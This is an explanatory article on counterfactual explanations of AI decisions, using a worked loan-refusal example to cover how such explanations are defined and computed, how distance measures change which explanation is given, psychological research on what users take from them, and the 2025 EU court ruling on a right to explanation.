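# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions: what they tell users and what users take from them

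## What a counterfactual explanation tells the user

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led an AI model to a different output. In the standard example, a bank's software turns down a loan application for $12,000, and the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved $8,000. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) put the number of published methods for computing counterfactual explanations at over 100, but they also cite a review of 117 papers, of which only 21% included any test with users.

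In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactuals as something companies could provide anyway. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, read the regulation differently in a 2025 judgment about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian mobile operator after an automated credit check. It found that people in that position have "a genuine right to an explanation", which a formula or a list of every step in the computation does not satisfy. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual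 explanation, although the court did not require that form.

### One refused loan

Suppose the bank's model uses three items of input, or features: the applicant's monthly income, the size of the loan, and a credit score that rates how reliably she has repaid past debts. The model computes

score = 2 × monthly income (in thousands of dollars) − loan (in thousands of dollars) + 0.05 × (credit score − 600)

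and the bank approves every application that scores zero or more. Real models are rarely this legible. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 weights.

The applicant earns $3,000 a month, wants to borrow $12,000 and has a credit score of 640. Her application scores 6 − 12 + 2 = −4, and the bank refuses it. She is four points short, and changing any one of these features could make up the difference.

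| Single change | New calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $5,000 instead of $3,000 | 10 − 12 + 2 | 0 |
| Loan of $8,000 instead of $12,000 | 6 − 8 + 2 | 0 |
| Credit score of 720 instead of 640 | 6 − 12 + 6 | 0 |

On a graph with monthly income on the horizontal axis and loan size on the vertical axis, each point represents a possible application from someone with a credit score of 640. The applications that score exactly zero form a straight line, where the loan equals twice the monthly income plus $2,000. This line is the decision boundary, where the model's decision changes. The bank approves applications on or below the line and refuses those above it, including the applicant's. A smaller loan would move her point straight down to the line, and a higher income would move it straight across. A better credit score would leave the point where it is and raise the line, which would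 reach her point at a score of 720.

She could also be approved by changing both amounts, with an income of $4,000 and a loan of $10,000. The refusal has infinitely many true counterfactual explanations, and somebody has to choose which of them she hears. The choice depends largely on how an algorithm measures the size of a change.

### The 2017 definition and what it asserts

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation in two parts. The first is the score the model returned and the values of the variables that led to it. The second is a different set of values for those variables and the score the model would have returned with them if all other variables had stayed constant. For the applicant, the model returned −4 because the loan was $12,000. Had the loan been $8,000, with her income and credit score unchanged, it would have returned 0. Wachter and colleagues add that,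 ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

Wachter and colleagues took the idea from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. They adapted this condition so that q explains why a person S believes p if S would not believe p were q false. For an AI decision, the model takes the place of S. They stress that such statements "only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who finds a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would have trusted a Leo less, but star signs have no bearing on honesty.

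A counterfactual explanation states that the model would make the other decision if given the changed input. Researchers call this property validity, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) observe in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that this makes the causes of a computer's decision easier to establish than the causes of natural events. However, the explanation cannot establish facts about the world outside the model, such as whether a higher credit score would make this applicant any more likely to repay.

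A counterfactual explanation describes what would change a model's output, which may differ from what would change the outcome the model predicts. For example, a different entry in a patient's record might lower a model's estimate of her stroke risk without changing the condition of her arteries. This limit is harder to see in loan examples, because approval is both the model's output and the event the applicant wants. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) also distinguishes the causal structure of a model from that of the world, and warns that the two are easy to confuse because common explanations sound causal.

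The applicant also can't conclude anything about the features her explanation leaves out. If the bank mentions only the loan, she may think her income was fine, but $2,000 more a month would also have reversed the decision. Wachter and colleagues note that, with the distance measures they use, a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

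The assumption that all other variables stay constant can be exactly right for a database record, even though a person's actual income rarely changes without changing something else. Suppose the applicant earns $5,000 but the bank has typed in $3,000 by mistake. Correcting the entry changes nothing else in her file, so the explanation shows her that the error is why she was denied the loan. Wachter and colleagues give this kind of audit as one reason for not using a causal model of the world. They also thought such a model would be very hard to build and even harder to explain to lay people.

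### Neighbouring ideas

The explanation most similar to a counterfactual is a plain causal one, such as "the bank refused the loan because it was for $12,000." It includes only the first part of the 2017 definition. Warren and colleagues wrote matched causal and counterfactual explanations for an app that judges whether drivers are over the legal alcohol limit. Some participants read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and others read that he would have been under it if he had drunk 3. Both explanations mention the number of units, but only the counterfactual gives a number that would have changed the result. Similarly, a loan applicant who is given only the causal explanation can't tell whether the bank would have approved $11,000.

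Feature importance, by contrast, scores how much each feature contributed to an output. Suppose the average applicant earns $4,000, asks for $10,000 and has a credit score of 660, which gives an output score of 1. Compared with that average, our applicant loses two points for her income, two for the loan amount and one for her credit score. She can tell from these scores which features weighed most, but not what changes would have been enough to alter the decision.

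Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that this problem comes from using importance scores to explain decisions and is not limited to one example. Suppose one system flags a case if it has property A or property B, another flags it only if it has both, and a case has both properties. Shapley values, a standard measure of importance, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. In both systems, they are one half for A and one half for B. But undoing the flag requires removing both properties in the "or" system and only one of them, either A or B, in the "and" system. The counterfactual explanations therefore differ even though the importance scores are identical. In another of their cases, the feature with the largest effect on the score has no effect on the decision, because the score passes the threshold without it.

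Their definition of a counterfactual explanation differs slightly from the 2017 one. They reset features to preset values, such as the average, and look for a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them are reset but not when only some are. With the averages above, resetting any one feature doesn't change the decision, but resetting income and loan together does. The applicant's explanation would therefore be that her income is below average and her loan is above average. This explanation differs from every row of the table but is equally true of the model.

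Recourse is a way for a person to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, separate two questions that applicants tend to confuse: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. A counterfactual explanation answers the first and can be found using only the model. Answering the second requires knowing how the features affect one another in life. If the applicant finds a better-paid job and uses part of the extra money to clear old debts, raising her credit score from 640 to 660, an income of $4,500 is enough (9 − 12 + 3 = 0), although the table lists $5,000. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, likewise holds that explanations need a causal model of the real-world system, as well as the predictive model, to guide action reliably.

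The last related concept, the adversarial example, comes from computer security. It is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output, such as a plastic turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. The same optimisation can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent.

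Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, nevertheless argues convincingly that the two concepts differ. An adversarial example must be an input that the model gets wrong, but a counterfactual need not be. Even if a classifier of handwritten digits is always right, one can take an image of a 3 and search for the most similar image that the classifier labels a 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because the classifier has labeled it correctly. The $8,000 application is likewise a counterfactual either way, and would be adversarial only if the bank should have refused it too. In Freiesleben's own loan example, the applicant gets the loan by declaring two more pets than she has.

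### Where expectation and perception part

What a user takes from a counterfactual explanation, as distinct from what it asserts, is an empirical question. The user may take away something other than what the designer expected the explanation to convey or achieve. This gap between expected and perceived explanations can take three forms.

Counterfactual explanations may leave people feeling that they understand more than they do. The applicant may be satisfied that she has grasped the bank's rule, yet be unable to work out that a friend with her credit score and $3,500 a month could borrow $9,000. In the drink-driving experiment, Warren and colleagues found that people given counterfactual explanations reported more satisfaction and trust than people given causal ones, but were not significantly better at predicting the app's decisions. They did predict better than people given no explanation,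 so their understanding had improved, though by less than their ratings would suggest.

People can infer things from a counterfactual explanation that it doesn't state, most obviously that something is a cause in the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments, with 364 people in all, about a system that predicted a man's salary. Some participants read, among other explanations, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned an office plant. For most of the features, participants who saw such explanations were more willing than those who saw only the prediction to recommend the corresponding action as a way to earn more.

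The scores that researchers compute for an explanation's quality do not reliably match the ratings that people give it. Changing only the loan alters one feature out of three, the best possible score on a count of changed features, but the applicant may still not find the explanation clear or satisfying. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations and compared the ratings with seven standard measures. The correlations were generally weak and varied with the dataset. The study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed modest ones, but a measure would need a strong correlation with human ratings to substitute for them.

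## How algorithms choose the small change

A refusal has many true explanations. Algorithms typically choose among them by solving some variant of the same optimisation problem (*Counterfactual Training*, 2026). They look for an input that gets the desired decision and differs as little as possible from the original.

### The search objective

Wachter and colleagues adapted the problem from the way developers train models. In training, the data stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual explanation, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. The algorithm looks for the input x′ that minimises

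λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input (the applicant's income, loan and credit score) and x′ is a candidate replacement. The first term penalizes the difference between the model's output for the candidate, f(x′), and the output she wants, y′. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the candidate and her actual application. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. Some authors put the weight on the distance instead, so a larger weight favors smaller changes.

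The search then goes as follows:

1. Start from a random x′ and a small λ.
2. Work out which way to nudge each feature to lower the total, nudge it, and repeat until the total stops falling. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard routine for training neural networks.
3. Check whether f(x′) is close enough to y′. If not, raise λ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat from other random starting points, because a search that only goes downhill can stop in a hollow that is not the lowest one.
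5. Keep the x′ with the lowest total. The results of the other runs can serve as alternative explanations.

Suppose only the loan can change, and the distance is the change in the loan divided by $40,000. The applicant needs a score of zero. The table gives the loan that minimises the total for four values of λ.

| λ | Best loan | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $12,000 | −4 |
| 0.01 | $9,250 | −1.25 |
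| 0.1 | $8,125 | −0.125 |
| 1 | $8,012.50 | −0.0125 |

At the lowest weight, the penalty for changing anything is larger than the penalty for missing the target, so the search returns her original application. Higher weights bring the loan closer to $8,000, but the bank would still refuse the loan found at the highest weight. Near the boundary, the squared miss becomes tiny while the distance term still favors staying close to the original application, so the search always stops slightly short. For its explanation to be true, the bank has to round down to $8,000 or aim for a score slightly above zero.

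### The properties designers ask for

A counterfactual x′ is **valid** if the model's output f(x′) falls on the other side of the decision boundary, so the user can rely on the explanation. Researchers report the share of valid explanations in a set.

The squared miss can also overshoot. Many models output a probability and approve anything above 0.5, so a search that aims for a probability of 1 goes well past the boundary and changes more than it needs to. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced it with a hinge loss:

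max(0, 1 − z × logit(f(x′)))

The logit is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability, and z is 1 if the user wants a yes and −1 if she wants a no. For a yes, the penalty is zero once the probability reaches about 0.73, so raising the probability further doesn't reduce the penalty.

Some searches find no valid counterfactual. When Liedeker and colleagues ran a published method on 1,625 mushrooms that a model had classified as edible or poisonous, the method produced valid counterfactuals for only 755.

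**Proximity** is the distance d(x, x′), usually a sum over the features:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

The scale sₖ makes dollars comparable with credit-score points. Designers expect a small distance to mean a small burden for the person making the change. For features with categories instead of numbers, Mothilal and colleagues count any change as 1 and no change as 0. Earning a doctorate then adds the same distance as changing occupation, although they acknowledge that a new degree is especially hard to get.

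**Sparsity** is the number of features for which xₖ and x′ₖ differ. Designers expect an explanation with fewer changes to be easier to understand and act on. The count is hard to minimise because it jumps by 1 as soon as a feature changes at all, which leaves no slope for the search to follow. After the search, Mothilal and colleagues restore features with small changes to their original values for as long as the decision stays reversed. *S-CFE*, by Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues, uses an optimiser that can handle such jumps directly.

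The distance formula above also favours sparse answers. Suppose the bank scales each change by the range of that feature in its records, which is $10,000 for monthly income, $40,000 for loan size and 550 points for credit score. Cutting the loan to $8,000 gives a distance of 0.10, and raising income to $5,000 gives 0.20. Making half of each change gives 0.15, so a mixture never has a shorter distance than the smaller single change. If the bank instead squares each scaled change before adding them up, the closest approved application has an income of about $3,290, a loan of $9,678 and a credit score of 662. The applicant would then have to change all three features a little.

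**Computational plausibility** requires the changed input to resemble the data on which developers trained the model. One common measure is the average distance from x′ to its m nearest training examples:

(1/m) × Σᵢ d(x′, nearest exampleᵢ)

Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible is supposed to spare users scenarios that could hardly occur. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values at under £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor area may raise the valuation above that mark. This explanation is sparse because it changes only one feature, but houses in the higher price bracket normally have more floor area too, so the altered house is not typical of them. Making it typical would require changing more features, and Van Looveren and Klaise found that sparsity and plausibility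 often conflict in this way.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, enforced plausibility more strictly by allowing only actual training examples as counterfactuals. The applicant would then see a real past case, even if a closer profile that isn't in the training data would also pass.

**Diversity** applies to a set of explanations. Mothilal and colleagues build a table with one row and one column for each explanation, in which the entry for explanations i and j is 1 / (1 + d(i, j)). Diversity is the determinant of this table. For two explanations it comes to

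1 − 1 / (1 + d)²

where d is the distance between them. Loans of $8,000 and $7,900 are only 0.0025 apart on the bank's ranges and get a diversity of 0.005. An $8,000 loan and a credit score of 720 are 0.245 apart and get 0.36. The hope is that a varied set will include something the user can do. *counterfactuals* (2023), which documents a software package of that name, argues that a set is more likely than a single explanation to satisfy preferences the user has never stated. The price is proximity, since alternatives that lie far from one another can't all be close to the original. Liedeker and colleagues use "diversity" for something else, namely how unrelated the changed features within one explanation are.

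**Actionability constraints** exclude changes that the person could not make. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, write two of them as

new age ≥ old age

if new education > old education, then new age > old age

Constraints can also hold a feature such as race fixed or cap income. Such rules should keep the algorithm from telling a user to become younger. But they can only reflect limits that someone has written down or that an algorithm can infer from the data, and they don't establish whether a particular applicant could make a permitted change or would want to.

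### From one term to many

Wachter's method uses only the miss, which is the gap between the model's output and the desired output, and the counterfactual's distance from the original. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for several counterfactuals at once. It minimises their average miss plus λ₁ times their average distance from the original, minus λ₂ times their diversity. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying various values and measuring the diversity and proximity of the results.

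Van Looveren and Klaise instead guide the search towards a typical member of the desired class. They have the model label a sample of the training data, and a second network, the encoder, condenses each example into a short list of numbers. For each class other than the original one, they average the lists for the examples nearest to the original input and call the result a prototype. The search then penalises the distance between the candidate and the nearest prototype. In one example, a search without this penalty altered an image of a 5 so that the model labelled it a 3, although it still looked like a 5. With the penalty, the search changed more of the image and produced a recognisable 6.

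Prototypes also save computation. If the developer can only query a model and not inspect it, working out which way to change each pixel of a 28-by-28 image takes 1,568 queries per step. With a prototype, the search can drop the miss term and query the model once per step to check whether the decision has changed. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) also aims to limit queries, by estimating where the decision boundary lies and querying the model only at the most informative points.

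More recent methods combine most of these properties. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) minimises a weighted sum of validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity terms, and allows constraints on which features may change and in which direction. If the search gets stuck, it adds random noise to the features it has already changed and tries again. FCx, by Markou and colleagues, trains a neural network to turn any input into a counterfactual, using a seven-part loss that covers similar properties.

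Every added term needs a weight, and the weights affect which explanation the algorithm produces. In GradCFA, the "user" who sets them is the person running the software. In the loan example, that would be someone at the bank, and the applicant would see only the result.

### Points and intervals

All the explanations so far are point counterfactuals, which name one alternative value, such as a loan of $8,000. An interval counterfactual names a range of values, any of which would change the decision. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* that almost all methods return a single point.

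Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, point out that minimising distance leaves a point counterfactual close to the decision boundary, where a tiny deviation can undo it. If the applicant asks for $8,000 but her credit score has slipped from 640 to 639, she scores −0.05 and the bank refuses her again. Their method therefore requires a whole region to pass:

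minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′ + s) ≥ threshold for every s in S

S is a set of possible deviations, typically a box that lets each feature vary by a fixed amount in either direction. Because a box contains infinitely many deviations, the algorithm works from a finite list. It finds the closest x′ that passes under every deviation on the list, then looks for the deviation in S that would make this x′ fail by the most. If there is one, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats both steps. The search ends when no deviation in S leads to a refusal.

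Suppose the bank wants to allow for deviations of $500 in the loan, $100 in monthly income and 10 points in the credit score. In the worst case, the applicant loses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 points for these, or 1.2 in total. The centre of the box must therefore be a loan of $6,800, and the bank can tell her that it would approve any loan between $6,300 and $7,300 provided her income stays between $2,900 and $3,100 and her credit score between 630 and 650. This gives her a margin for error, but the suggested loan is $1,200 smaller. A narrower box would reduce the loan by less but give her a smaller margin.

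In an experiment on house prices, Röber and colleagues used boxes a tenth as wide as each feature's range. Intervals were the only type of explanation that significantly improved people's estimates compared with no explanation.

### Two rulers, two explanations

Methods that look for the closest input with a different decision differ mainly in how they define closeness, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). Different definitions can give very different answers. Wachter and colleagues asked what would lower a law student's predicted grade to average, given a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. With squared differences and no scaling, the answer was an exam score of 45.9 and a grade-point average of −1.6, which is impossible. A one-point change counted the same in both features, even though grade-point averages cover a much smaller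 range. With the same model but scaled features and absolute differences, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

For that second answer, they scaled each feature by its median absolute deviation, or MAD. The MAD for income is the median of the distances between each applicant's income and the median income. If it is $1,500, about half of all applicants earn within $1,500 of the median. *counterfactuals* instead uses the range, the difference between the highest and lowest values in the data. A single extremely high earner can stretch the range, but a few of them barely affect the MAD.

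Take the bank's ranges from above, and suppose the MADs are $1,500 for income, $2,500 for the loan and 80 points for the credit score. The three single changes that would get the applicant approved then have these distances:

| Single change | Divided by range | Divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by $2,000 | 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.20 | 2,000 / 1,500 = 1.33 |
| Loan down by $4,000 | 4,000 / 40,000 = **0.10** | 4,000 / 2,500 = 1.6 |
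| Credit score up by 80 | 80 / 550 = 0.145 | 80 / 80 = **1.0** |

Borrowing less is the smallest change when the algorithm uses ranges but the largest when it uses MADs, in which case the explanation is that she should improve her credit score instead. Most other applicants ask for similar amounts, so $4,000 is a big difference by the standards of a typical loan, but a few very large loans make it small compared with the full range. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both columns, and both explanations are true.

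A third way to measure the size of a change uses the recipient's own words. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, argue that a change explains little if the person would describe the old and new values in the same way. An applicant who calls both 640 and 645 a "fair" credit score would not notice a five-point rise. The researchers modified DiCE to measure distance between such descriptions and tested it on a model that predicts delays of US flights. Every change would have altered the description in only 30.8% of the explanations from ordinary DiCE, against 100% with the modified version, which guarantees this by design. The two versions also tended to change different features for the same model. However, the descriptions came from a common-sense vocabulary that the researchers supplied, and their tests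 with users were still under way.

If changes are divided by each feature's range, a tenth of the range of loans counts as the same burden as a tenth of the range of incomes. If they are divided by the MAD, a change counts as small when applicants commonly differ by that much. Counting the changed features assumes that one large change is easier to grasp than two small ones. Measuring nearness to the training data assumes that typical cases are believable, although Kuhl and colleagues distinguish this computational plausibility from what people find plausible.

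To estimate how much a person would learn from a set of explanations, Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple classifier that gives each new case the decision of the most similar example it has seen. The classifier stands in for someone who generalises rationally from the examples, but the researchers stress that end users ultimately have to evaluate the explanations. A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found a notable mismatch between widely used metrics and what users preferred. Even when an algorithm can prove that $8,000 is the closest approved loan under a given distance measure, only applicants can confirm that the measure reflects what is close for them.

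## The argument that what-if scenarios help people

Advocates of counterfactual explanations have a reason to expect them to help people, and it comes from psychology. The reasoning is scattered over many papers, but it comes down to four steps:

1. People explain by contrast. They want to know why one thing happened and not another.
2. People imagine how events could have gone differently, above all after bad outcomes, and use what they imagine to plan.
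3. The counterfactuals that algorithms compute are alternatives of the same kind.
4. People will therefore understand computed counterfactuals, and can use them to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a different one next time.

According to Kuhl and colleagues, many researchers in explainable AI took the evidence for the first two steps to mean that counterfactual explanations are intuitive, and often discounted the need to test them with users. There is also a legal argument, largely independent of the psychology.

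### Why this and not that

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He concluded that when people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than some other event Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that he reviews, people asked to describe robots mentioned more features overall, while people asked to explain why a robot belonged to its category picked out the features that set the categories apart.

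Contrastive explanations are attractive for AI because they are shorter than full ones. A full explanation of why a classifier labelled an image as a beetle would have to cover the animal's legs, eyes, wings and stinger. Explaining why it chose beetle rather than spider requires only the fact that the animal has six legs.

But people often leave the foil unstated, and the right answer depends on it. When the loan applicant asks why the bank refused her, the answer is her income if she is thinking of a colleague with the same credit score who borrowed $12,000 on an income of $5,000 a month. The answer is her credit score if she is thinking of how the bank approved the same loan two years ago, when she earned the same but had a credit score of 720.

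If the applicant just expected approval, asking why she was refused rather than approved hardly narrows the answer. Lipton argued that a full answer to "why P rather than not-P?" has to list every cause of P, and "approved" just means "not refused". Her income, the loan and her credit score all belong on the list. An algorithm that minimises distance will still pick one of them, whichever question she had in mind.

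Some philosophers also deny that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people who ask out of curiosity may want an uninterrupted chain of causes. For example, no single contrast will satisfy an applicant who is curious about how credit scoring works.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a contrastive explanation need not contain a what-if. The foil is a different outcome, such as approval, while the counterfactual is a different cause, such as a smaller loan, and Miller warns against confusing them. "It has six legs" answers the question about the beetle without describing another animal. Likewise, "You asked for too much" explains why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her. So even if all explanation is contrastive, that is a reason to pick out a relevant difference, which a plain causal explanation can also do.

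### What people imagine after a bad outcome

People think of what-ifs without prompting. In the research that Kuhl and colleagues review, they do so more when an outcome is negative or unexpected, and a refused loan is often both. According to the functional theory of counterfactual thinking, such thoughts help people form intentions, which then guide what they do. For example, an applicant who thinks "if only I had asked for less" may ask for less next time. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, drew on the psychology of such thoughts to argue that counterfactuals can help make opaque systems understandable.

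But people seem to think of causes more easily than counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people reflecting on an imagined negative event came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts.

One likely reason is the effort that counterfactuals require. To follow "if you had asked for $8,000, the bank would have approved", the applicant has to keep in mind both what happened and what didn't, and compare the two. An eye-tracking study, also cited by Warren and colleagues, is consistent with this. People who heard a counterfactual looked at several images on the screen, while those who heard a causal statement looked at only one.

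Warren and colleagues point to evidence that people draw difficult inferences more readily from counterfactual statements than from factual ones. They therefore expected counterfactual explanations to teach people more than causal ones, but their experiment found no significant difference.

The evidence supports a modest version of the premise. People often imagine alternatives when things go wrong, but they don't usually explain events this way. The functional theory also concerns thoughts that people come up with on their own. The bank's explanation starts from the applicant's file rather than from something she remembers doing, as her own "if only" does.

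### Whether a computed alternative is the same kind of thing

The evidence so far is about questions people ask and scenarios they make up, while the conclusion is about sentences that an algorithm produces. Only the premise that the two kinds of alternative are the same connects them, so the argument depends most on this premise, which also has the least support. Warren and colleagues observe that most claims about which computed counterfactuals are "good" for users rest on intuition. In the review they cite, only about 7% of papers tested the specific properties of their proposed method.

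When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to change something that was necessary for it to happen. A valid counterfactual explanation also changes something that was necessary for the outcome. If the applicant had asked for a smaller loan and changed nothing else, the bank would have approved the application.

People and algorithms differ in how they choose among the many things they could undo. An algorithm typically picks the smallest change. Psychologists have studied people's choices mostly through stories about accidents and deaths, several of which Miller describes.

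In Kahneman and Tversky's story, Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car. He had driven through a yellow light, and the truck's teenage driver was under the influence of drugs. Some participants read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and others that he had taken his normal route but left early. They then imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". The first group more often changed the route, and the second more often changed the early departure. When participants had to empathise with the driver's family instead, they more often changed something the driver had done.

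When people imagine a different outcome, they also tend to undo events that someone could control. In a story used by Girotto and colleagues, Mr Bianchi comes home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was late because he chose to stop at a bar and because of three things he had not intended, such as heavy traffic. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence of events. McCloy and Byrne used a similar story with several controllable delays and found that people were more likely to blame inappropriate ones, such as stopping for a burger. People also tend to undo recent events rather than earlier ones.

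Suppose the applicant's credit score was 720 until last month, when she forgot to pay a bill and it fell to 640. She will probably think "if only I had paid that bill", because the lapse was recent, unusual for her and under her control. The bank's model has only the number 640. Whether the explanation mentions her credit score or the loan depends on how the algorithm scales distances, so the explanation would match her own thought only by coincidence.

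People are also reluctant to adjust quantities. In research cited by Warren and colleagues, people imagining how an accident could have been avoided did not spontaneously change continuous variables such as time or speed. The participants who changed Mr Jones's departure were mainly undoing an unusual event, his leaving early, rather than adjusting a number. All three features in the loan example are continuous. Warren and colleagues suggest that an applicant might find it easier to understand that her credit score must go from bad to good than that it must go from 3.4 to 4.6.

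*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) also counts against the premise. It directly compared computed counterfactuals with ones that people had made for the same errors by an AI system, and found the computed ones implausible when judged against the human-made ones.

People can follow a scenario they would never have thought of. The applicant can easily grasp that the bank would have approved $8,000, and an explanation that only repeated her own "if only" would teach her nothing. But advocates who defend computed alternatives on this ground lose most of their support from psychology. If computed alternatives differ from the ones people imagine, the usefulness of imagined alternatives is weak evidence about computed ones, so researchers have to test them directly.

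Byrne's position is more cautious than the four-step argument. She holds that some counterfactuals help more than others, and that findings about the ones people create should guide their use in AI. On this view, designers should aim to make AI counterfactuals resemble human what-ifs and cannot assume that they already do.

### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Wachter and colleagues proposed that explanations should help people understand why an algorithm reached a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get the result they want in future. An explanation that people find natural may still serve some of these aims better than others.

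Wachter and colleagues set a modest standard for understanding. They wanted people to learn which external facts a decision depended on, and left aside the model's internal logic, which can involve millions of variables. The applicant can learn this much from one sentence, but she may believe she has learned more. *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Byrne, 2023) describes research in which people thought they understood a system very well until they had to explain how it worked.

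Counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions mainly by helping them find errors in their data. The GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate data, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation saves that person from checking them all, because it identifies data that influenced the decision.

A counterfactual explanation may still fail to reveal a mistake in the applicant's data. If the bank has mistyped her $5,000 income as $3,000 but the algorithm picks a smaller loan as the closest change, she learns only that the bank would have approved $8,000. She might accept that loan and never find out that she qualified for the full $12,000.

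The explanation may also have little effect on the outcome of her complaint. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that it has no practical effect if a human reviewer disregards the algorithm and decides the case afresh.

The explanation helps the applicant change the decision only if the bank keeps using the same model. Suppose the bank raises the baseline for credit scores from 600 to 620 before she returns. Her application for $8,000 now scores 6 − 8 + 1 = −1, and the bank refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that companies could promise people by contract the result they wanted if they met the stated terms within a certain period.

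The aims can also conflict. Suppose a lender's model would have approved an applicant if she were ten years younger. She can't change her age, so a designer who wants to help people get loans will exclude this explanation with an actionability constraint, even though it might be her best reason to contest the refusal. Offering several varied explanations would ease the conflict, but it would also give people more to keep in mind.

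### The legal argument

Companies have reasons not to explain their models in detail. Doing so might reveal trade secrets or other people's data, or help applicants game the system. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations largely avoid these problems, because they disclose only how one result depends on a few facts about one person. They want companies to offer such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those in which a human played a part.

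In 2017, they read the GDPR as making no explicit link between explaining a decision and contesting it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a different conclusion on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which concerned the customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The court held that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

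Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency that had assessed the customer, told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score the agency disclosed showed very good credit standing, although the agency had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court's expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value.

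The CJEU set a more general standard. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it used, and the company must explain this even if its model is complex. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain the difference too.

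The passage about variations in the data comes directly after these requirements. The CJEU left the decision to the Austrian court, writing that for profiling of this kind it "could, inter alia, find" information about such variations sufficiently transparent and intelligible. In *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the law firm Arthur Cox likewise concludes only that such information "may be sufficient" in cases such as credit scoring.

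A single counterfactual explanation is probably not enough, because it leaves out other data that the bank used. It would be safer to list all the data and state how much each item would have had to differ to change the decision. The explanation would also have to match the model that made the decision. A counterfactual computed from a simplified copy of that model could repeat the problem in the Austrian case, where the customer received an explanation that was inconsistent with the decision to refuse her.

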